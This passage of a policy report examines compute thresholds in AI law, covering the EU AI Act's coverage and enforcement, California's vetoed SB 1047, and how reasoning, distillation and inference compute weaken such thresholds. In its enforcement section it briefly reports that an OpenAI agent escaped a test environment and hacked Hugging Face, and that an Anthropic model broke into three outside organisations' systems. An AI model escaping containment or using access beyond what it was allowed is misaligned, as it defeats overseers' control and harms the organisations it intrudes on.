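A relative threshold treats large and small models alike, since the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. But it is a poor guide to danger, because stripping out a model's safeguards takes very little compute. The modifications that worry safety researchers most are therefore the least likely to make anyone a provider. The rule also seems to leave a gap just below the main threshold. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the resulting model has taken 1.1 × 10^25. But the first company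 never passed the threshold, and the second added less than a third of the original compute, so on the rough test it isn't a provider. The Commission would have to step in and designate the model.

A developer can also stay outside the Act by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution. If a European company then builds the model into a product, that company becomes the provider. A start-up using a large foreign open-weight model could therefore be responsible for a training run it knows little about.

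### How many models the threshold will cover

The Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk, but that this might change. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already predicted that it would. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he estimated almost the same chip costs as Heim and Koessler, then added 50% for bugs and failed runs. His totals were about $10 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26.

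Very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent $10 million, and Clark guessed that Mistral had spent that much on Mistral Large. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected. Anthropic has an interest in where such thresholds fall and has since used the 10^25 figure in its proposals for US law, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

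A year later, Kumar and Manning (2025) made a proper forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They started with 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, then projected that the compute the world devotes to AI would grow by a median of about 4.1 times a year. That rate combines an estimate of 3.4, given three-quarters of the weight, with the historical rate of 6.3. They assumed that training released models would use 40% of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

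Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023 about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and the pattern had been fairly stable since 2017, so they assumed it would continue. They varied the largest run's share of each year's total from 5% to 50%, and drew simulated models until they had used up the compute in each size range.

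| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Each year adds more models than the year before. The numbers aren't a forecast of how many models the Act will cover, because they include models that developers release only outside the EU and some that may not be general-purpose, such as video generators. But the database also leaves out less prominent models, and the forecast ignores companies that become providers by modifying another company's model.

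Clark was right about the number of models, since there were about 30 by April 2025. His prediction about companies is harder to judge, because one company can release several models a year. It's also unclear whether the growth surprised lawmakers. They gave the Commission the power to change the threshold, which suggests they expected some growth, though perhaps not this much.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Under this threshold, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. The forecast is steady partly because the method assumes that compute will keep being divided among large and small models as it was before 2024. Still, a regulator could plan its staffing much more easily around a steady count than around one that grows faster each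 year.

But developers would find a moving threshold harder to plan for, because whether it covered their models would depend on what their competitors did. If the largest run so far took 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B would be above it. If another company then finished a run of 5 × 10^26, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^25 and Llama would fall below it, even though the model had not changed. Competitors may also keep their compute secret, and then outsiders could not work out the threshold.

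The better design depends on the danger. A threshold that moves with the frontier makes sense if regulators mainly want to examine abilities that nobody has seen before. A fixed threshold makes more sense if they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, because a model with that ability doesn't become harmless when a stronger one comes out. The Act combines the two approaches. Its number is fixed, but a developer can escape the upper tier by showing that its model is no longer among the most advanced. Individual developers and the officials who read their arguments therefore have to keep the threshold current.

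The Commission could also raise the threshold. The Act's preamble, in a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and says capability benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission can make these changes without a new law, but the Parliament or the member states can block them within three months. The Commission's research centre commissioned the study by Erben and colleagues on whether compute is a good measure, but the threshold in the Act was still 10^25 in July 2026. On Kumar and Manning's median estimates, raising it to 10^26 would roughly halve the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2028. It would also put Llama 3.1 405B and every other open-weight model between the two figures below the threshold.

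### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a few days earlier and did not change that date. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The rules for the largest models are therefore in force well before most of the rules for particular uses, although the original proposal covered only particular uses.

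The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how far an evaluation can go. Officials can ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own staff have, and can make the developer switch off logging so that it can't watch what they test. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 staff.

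The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than thirty developers received them. Some requests were about copyright and transparency, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), and the others were about the safety of the most advanced models, so not all of the recipients necessarily have models above 10^25.

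Safety had become urgent that summer after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. The AI Office found both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

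Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they are put on the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, points out that OpenAI was testing its model internally when the model escaped. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the Act does cover them, since they treat a model's life as beginning with pre-training and expect safety work throughout. If the narrower reading is right, a company could train a model with far more than 10^25 operations and have no duties for it under the Act until release.

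The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any action against an open-weight developer. It hasn't published the full list of companies that received requests, so some open-weight developers may be on it. Its strongest power, ordering a recall, would be much weaker against them because a developer could take down only its own copy of the model. To stop a dangerous open-weight model, the Commission would have to act before release, and for that it largely depends on the developer to notify it early.

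## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the objections of open-weight developers

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to decide before release whether a very large model was safe enough, and penalized them if they were careless. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Both houses had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Companies and researchers on both sides set out their positions in public letters, many of them about how the bill would affect open-weight models.

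### What the bill covered and required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined two kinds of "covered model":

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing power cost more than $100 million
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if that computing power cost more than $10 million

The cost included only compute, not salaries or data, and was calculated at average cloud prices when training began. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to meet both conditions. Llama 3.1 405B, then the strongest open-weight model, had used less than 5 × 10^25 operations.

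Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that the version the Senate passed in May also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That test would have covered cheaper and cheaper models as training methods improved. As a concession, Wiener replaced it with the $100 million minimum cost. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the number of operations every year, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation. If the compute a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $25 million in 2028, and a model would by then need about four times as many operations to fall under the bill.

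SB 1047 would have required developers to take several steps before training a covered model: secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model, when it would shut the model down, and how it would deal with the risk of other people modifying it. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and dangerous details redacted, and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor each year.

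The bill prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of similar gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

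The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Damages were separate, and the bill did not cap them.

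### Why open weights made these duties harder

The shutdown requirement was the most obvious problem, because open-weight developers don't control downloaded copies. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought open developers would find it essentially impossible to track changes to their models or make sure an off switch worked. Meta told Wiener in June that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

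Testing was a harder problem for open-weight developers than shutdown. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer might train it to refuse such requests. A closed developer could also point to its other controls and argue that the remaining risk was reasonable. An open-weight developer would have only the refusals, which users can remove, so it would probably have had to show that the model was safe without them. The bill might therefore have allowed a company to sell access to a model but not to publish its weights.

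Understanding AI concluded that Meta might have to stop releasing its largest models to comply. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the same prediction in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the evidence did not yet justify losing these releases, and cited the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's July 2024 report, which recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them.

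Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that develop or distribute open software and models, compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is a little unfair, since the bill was about mass casualties. Understanding AI's example of a truck is closer. People have turned trucks into bombs, yet a law that made manufacturers certify that this wouldn't happen would in effect ban trucks. A model that helps attackers break into networks may help defenders even more, but it wasn't clear whether Meta could cite that benefit as a defence in court.

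Supporters did not deny that the bill might stop some open releases. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Understanding AI that any release the bill stopped was one that should not have gone ahead. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source, but not in all circumstances. *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024) gives the example of an open model that people were using on a huge scale to make child sexual abuse images. The developer had forbidden this in its terms but could no longer withdraw the model.

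### What the amendments changed

In mid-August the Assembly's appropriations committee amended the bill. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the main changes. The table compares the earlier draft with the final text on the points critics had raised.

| Objection | Earlier draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake about risk could lead to criminal charges | Developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, with civil penalties only |
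| The legal standard is unclear | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", a standard that courts already use |
| A new regulator would have too much power | A Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, plus a board that approves its rules |
| Developers can't shut down downloaded copies | Arguably required for covered models | Required only for copies the developer controls |
| Small teams that fine-tune a model would have duties | No minimum cost for fine-tuning | A $10 million minimum |
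| The original developer would answer for other people's versions | Yes | Yes, with an unclear exception for cheap fine-tuning |

The bill's final text settled the argument about shutdown. Before the amendments, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had written that the "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", because nobody would build on a program that its developer could delete (Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI companies, read the July draft as applying the shutdown requirement to every covered model, whoever controlled it. Under the final wording, the requirement did not extend to a start-up's own copy of another developer's open model. A start-up that depended on a closed model could lose access, but its supplier can already cut it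 off without the bill.

Responsibility for modified versions was much less settled. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives" did not cause critical harms, but the definition of a derivative had an odd gap. The last column of the table below applies that definition literally.

| What someone else does with a downloaded covered model | Legal status of the result | Who has duties for that version |
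|---|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged or combines it with other software | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | Not on the list of derivatives | Nobody |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, with more than 3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model | Whoever fine-tuned it |

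3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. On this reading, Meta would have been responsible if a stranger spent $15 million retraining its model, but not if a stranger spent $500 removing the safeguards. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, understood the amendment to leave responsibility for less expensive fine-tuning with the original model's developer.

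Other parts of the text support that reading. The protocol had to cover the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, regardless of what those modifications cost. The attorney general could also argue that the original release had "materially enabled" the harm, so a cautious lawyer at Meta would not have relied on the gap.

Still, the bill did not make developers liable for misuse alone, though Li had suggested it would. The attorney general had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care. A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how well the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. That comparison might have hurt open-weight developers if closed rivals had set the standard with monitoring that open developers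 can't do.

An open-weight developer also could not use its licence to pass the liability on to users, because the bill voided such terms. The amendments therefore dealt with the shutdown problem but left most of the uncertainty about modified versions unresolved.

### Who changed their minds

Anthropic (2024) had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they adopted many of the company's proposals. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Anthropic liked the requirement that companies write safety protocols and be honest about them, and thought liability would encourage companies to make the protocols effective. It still worried about the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. It did not object to the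 threshold, which it said would cover large developers like itself and largely exempt smaller ones.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter dated the same day, but for a different reason from the open-weight developers. It argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It did not object to compute thresholds, and it praised President Biden's executive order, which also used 10^26 operations. Its only comment on open and closed models was that the federal government was best placed to strike the balance between them.

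Meta remained opposed after the final votes, saying the bill would "break from the state's long tradition of fostering open-source innovation", according to CalMatters (2024). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also spoke out against it, while Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, supported it. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies would not need a licence.

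No amendment to the duties could have satisfied some opponents. Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and runs an AI investment fund, wrote in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024) that the bill made a basic mistake by regulating the technology instead of its applications. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged the August changes but objected that the bill still regulated "model development instead of misuse". Mistral had made a similar argument in Europe the year before. The argument works well for harms that courts can deal with afterwards, such as discrimination in hiring, but less well for an engineered epidemic, where punishing the culprit comes too late. Bengio compared the bill to rules that require manufacturers to test medicines and aircraft before anyone uses them.

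### Did the bill protect the largest companies?

Opponents also argued that the bill would shield the richest companies from competition. One concern was regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the body that is supposed to regulate them. Ng warned that the five-member board of the proposed Frontier Model Division would be an easy target for lobbyists, who could push for rules that open-source projects couldn't afford to follow. The amendments abolished the division, but the risk of capture remained because the final bill created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state agency's rules. The bill reserved a seat for the open-source community and barred members from having a financial interest in any company that the board regulated.

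The other version is about cost. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" for this kind of work, while start-ups would have to pay outside lawyers. Supporters answered that start-ups would generally not have these duties, because few spend $100 million on training one model.

The bill's text shows that its supporters were mostly right. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models, but the bill counted the cost of the compute for a single model, not the money a company had raised. A start-up that raised $150 million and spent it on staff, data and several models would have been exempt. One that spent it all on a single training run would have been covered, but a company able to spend that much on one run could probably also afford an audit.

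The firm also warned that at least three existing models were above 3 × 10^25 operations, but it misapplied that threshold, which was for the compute used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The firm's figures were for entire training runs.

Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla's group both expected start-ups to pass the compute threshold as chips improved. That is a real problem with the EU's threshold, but the $100 million condition would have largely prevented it in California. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California Bill SB 1047* identified a drawback of this condition. The bill might cover one company's model but not an equivalent that a rival trained six months later for less than $100 million. If compute prices halve every two years, the condition would exempt only equivalents of models that had cost up to about $119 million after six months, and up to $400 million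 after four years. This would help start-ups, but it would also put increasingly capable models outside the bill.

The final text of SB 1047 would not have applied to everyone who modified a covered model, although Andreessen Horowitz claimed that anyone who did so "in any way" would be subject to the law. For example, a small company that downloaded a covered open model, fine-tuned it for $20,000 and sold it as a legal assistant would not have been a developer, so it would not have needed a protocol, an auditor or a shutdown switch. The same would have been true if it only added software around the model.

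But they would still have needed someone to publish the model. Lofgren pointed out that small companies have advanced models only because bigger ones release them. If Meta had kept its next model closed, the legal start-up would have had to use a weaker open model or become a customer of a company like OpenAI. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, also feared greater "reliance on proprietary systems". The $100 million threshold doesn't solve this problem, because the companies it exempts still depend on models released by the companies it covers.

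How much the bill would have helped closed companies therefore depends on how many open releases it would have stopped, which nobody can know now. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Google told legislators that it would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Their opposition is evidence that they weren't behind the bill. It's weaker evidence that they wouldn't have gained from it, since a company may oppose a rule that hurts it even if the rule hurts its competitors more.

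### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. He wrote that the key question was whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations behind a model, or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He did not use the open-weight developers' main argument, and he mentioned neither open models nor liability for modified versions.

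He preferred the second for two main reasons. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". The bill also applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

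The governor's point about small models was a good criticism of SB 1047. After 2027, the state agency could have lowered the bill's threshold for training operations but not its $100 million minimum training cost, so it could never have extended the bill to a dangerous model that cost less to train. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to designate such a model. Wiener had added the minimum to reassure start-ups and open-source developers, but it made the bill more vulnerable to this criticism.

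But if some small models are dangerous, that is a reason to add another way of covering models while continuing to use compute. Leaving the largest models unregulated as well doesn't make anyone safer. Any law that covers only part of a problem can create a false sense of security.

The objection that the law should regulate uses rather than models is broader, because it applies to any rule that singles out a model before anyone has used it, whether by compute, cost or tested capability. It is convincing for discrimination or medical errors, where the setting determines the harm, but much less so for the harms in SB 1047. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use an ordinary chatbot or a downloaded model, and no one will have registered that as a high-risk use. A rule based on use would suit open-weight developers, since it would put the duties on someone else, but it would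 miss the attackers the bill was aimed at.

Newsom was also partly wrong to treat computations and actual risks as alternatives, because SB 1047 used both. It used compute and cost to decide which developers had to test their models, and whether they could release a model then depended on the risk they found. This is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, although the bill required more than reporting from the developers it covered. Taken literally, evaluating actual risks "regardless" of size would mean testing small models too, which would burden start-ups and open-source developers far more than the bill would have.

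Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", which is a fair demand of any threshold. Nobody had shown that catastrophic risk began at 10^26 operations or $100 million. The main argument for those numbers was that they applied to few companies and to models whose abilities were still unknown. Such a threshold can justify requiring tests, but it can't show that a model above it is dangerous or that one below it is safe. The veto message is therefore a reason not to rely on compute alone, but it doesn't rule out using compute as one criterion.

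Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a disaster before regulating catastrophic risks, and said that a state law might be justified if Congress did not act. On the day of the veto, he announced that outside experts would help the state (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). Their recommendations became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, Office of Senator Scott Wiener).

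## DeepSeek, reasoning models and the technical objections to compute thresholds

In 2024, before Newsom's veto, researchers made a technical case against using training compute as a regulatory threshold. Two models soon strengthened that case. OpenAI's o1, released late that year, was the first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1, published with open weights in January 2025, came close to o1 on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the training compute.

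### The objections in 2024

Sara Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, which develops language models and publishes the weights of some. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker called the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker mainly argued that developers can improve a model in many ways besides adding training compute, such as using cleaner data, better training methods and new designs. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

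These examples compare models by size, so they don't prove much about compute. A small model trained on far more text can take as much compute as a large one, as Chinchilla did compared with the larger Gopher. Falcon 180B was also never the best model of its day. A threshold fails only if models below it match the best ones above it, or at least become dangerous.

Hooker's argument about prediction was stronger. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. Skill at writing code has risen fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other abilities have risen erratically. Nobody could therefore say how many operations it would take for a dangerous ability to appear, and no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Hooker warned that a threshold set too high would be merely "decorative".

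A count of operations also does not reflect safety work. Two models trained with the same compute are treated the same even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Developers of closed models can fairly object to this, but the objection is weaker from open-weight developers, because users can remove the refusals. Hooker also pointed out that a single threshold penalizes models that serve many languages, since each extra language takes more compute.

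Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper for policymakers, drew on Hooker's essay and put more weight on distinguishing capability from risk. It compared using compute thresholds to judging electricity's danger by wattage, when the same wattage can run a refrigerator or flow through a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive is less dangerous than a similar one that summarizes hospital notes. This resembles Mistral's and Andrew Ng's argument for regulating how models are used, and it is just as weak when someone wants a model's help with a weapon.

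Hooker suggested replacing the fixed threshold with a moving one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the dangers they worried about, and examine the top 5% or 10%. The European Union defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median, so the line rises with wages. But someone would have to test all the AI models to rank them, and the result would depend on which models were included. If the ranking covered every text-generating model on Hugging Face, regulators would have to examine more than 10,000 models to cover the top 5%.

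### What o1 and R1 added

R1 was below the thresholds yet close to the best model in the world, which was true of none of Hooker's examples. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which is 40% of the EU's threshold and 4% of the threshold in the US order. Epoch guesses that o1 took 4 × 10^25 operations, which would put it above the EU's threshold, but this assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o.

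DeepSeek built R1 on V3, the mixture-of-experts model from the first section. It also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts problems and the training program rewards correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero scored 10% at the start and 71% after 8,000 training steps. According to Epoch AI, this training used a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training.

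*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that reasoning models undermined nearly every major AI law in force or in draft. Lawmakers had assumed that progress came from larger pre-training runs, which only a few rich companies could afford and which regulators could monitor by tracking chips. If companies could advance in other ways, regulators would face many more developers using many more methods. Caputo also thought that more pre-training might soon stop improving models, because the supply of human text is limited.

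The second prediction hasn't come true so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the compute used for the largest training runs was still growing about fivefold a year. Training methods have become more efficient at the same time, which makes it harder to judge a model's capabilities from the number of operations used to train it.

### Better algorithms and data

Each year developers find ways to reach the same level of ability with less training compute. Suppose the compute needed falls threefold a year. A model that needed 10^26 operations will need only 10^25 after t years, where:

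10^26 ÷ 3^t = 10^25, so 3^t = 10 and t = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If training the model took 10^26 operations in January 2026, a developer could match it with 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and with 10^25 by early February 2028. A threshold of 10^26 operations, just low enough to cover the original, would then be ten times too high to cover an equally capable model.

A well-known 2024 study gave a central estimate of threefold a year for algorithmic progress, but newer estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho puts the rate at about tenfold a year, including improvements in post-training. He gives an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

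*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher figure still. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The paper's estimate is for matching an ability that another model already has, and it depends on how much weight each level of ability gets. Epoch AI lists the same study with a median of sixteenfold and an overall guess of twentyfold.

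| Annual fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's headline figure | 7 months |

The estimates vary so much because few models have both known training compute and comparable test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how wrong an estimate from just two models can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. The more likely reason is that xAI used its compute less efficiently. If the difference were a normal month's progress, efficiency would improve more than 240 million-fold (5^12) a year.

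Algorithmic progress may help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extended to 10^23 operations, the trend gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though the experiments stopped at 10^18. If most progress works like this, small developers will catch up more slowly than the headline rates suggest. But Ho thinks much of the progress has come from better data, including text written by stronger models, and small developers can use that too.

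*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that regulators will have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that this may eventually stop working. If a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, regulators would have no large cluster to monitor. Even an A100, which is a data-centre chip, performs only about 10^22 operations in a year at full speed. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations to train today. If that requirement fell tenfold a year, a single A100 could do the training within a year's running time four years from now. If it fell threefold a year, reaching that point would take a little over eight years. Nobody knows whether either trend can last that long.

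### Reasoning training

Some training operations improve a model much more than others. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, o1 at its highest effort setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

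It also estimates that using the same compute for further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. This is consistent with the scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues, which predicts that 10% more compute lowers the loss by only about half a percent. But OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and it hasn't published the compute for either model. o1-high also writes far more text before it answers, so training produced only part of the gain.

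A developer who counts post-training has to include the operations used in reasoning training, but the law gives each of them the same weight as an operation in pre-training. A model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and 9 × 10^23 of reasoning training is just below the EU's threshold, yet it may be much more capable than a model that used 2 × 10^25 on pre-training alone.

The reduction in training compute may not last. Epoch AI reported that companies were increasing the compute they used for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, reasoning training would soon use more compute than pre-training and push the total back up. Before that, the total fell for at least one developer. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch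 AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop.

### More computation per answer

A developer can also leave the model alone and let it work longer on each answer. A simple way is to generate many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that on one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute. They give two rough exchange rates:

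| Type of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute it can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

A developer could train a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and run it with 1,000 times the usual inference compute. By one estimate, it would perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations, though the estimate is very approximate and comes from research published in 2023, before reasoning models. On most tasks the benefit levels off beyond that increase in inference. It continues in mathematics and coding, probably because a computer can check which attempts are right. A computer can also check whether an attack on software works, so extra inference may make up for less training more readily in hacking than in biology.

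Cost limits this method but doesn't rule it out. A company with millions of customers can't easily spend 1,000 times as much on every answer, but an attacker who needs only one good answer might spend that much to get it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on several benchmarks had fallen five- to tenfold a year, so a result that costs $1,000 one year may cost $100 to $200 the next.

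Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference compute into its equivalent in training compute and add it to the total. This could work for a closed model, because the developer runs it and knows how much compute each answer uses. But the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how users will run it, and the same model would be below the threshold for a user who needs only quick answers and above it for one who runs it for hours on a problem.

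### Distillation

DistilBERT, an early student model, learned from Google's larger language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce training compute by up to about ten times, though their examples range from a 60% saving to a model that used 50 times less compute than its teacher. Epoch AI was more cautious in April 2026, concluding that a student model can come close to its teacher's general abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Savings on narrow tasks can be much larger.

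DeepSeek's own experiments show what a student loses as it gets smaller. The company trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
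| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student model did well on MATH, but it scored less than half as high as R1 on GPQA Diamond. A regulator who looked only at MATH would think that distillation had made training compute irrelevant.

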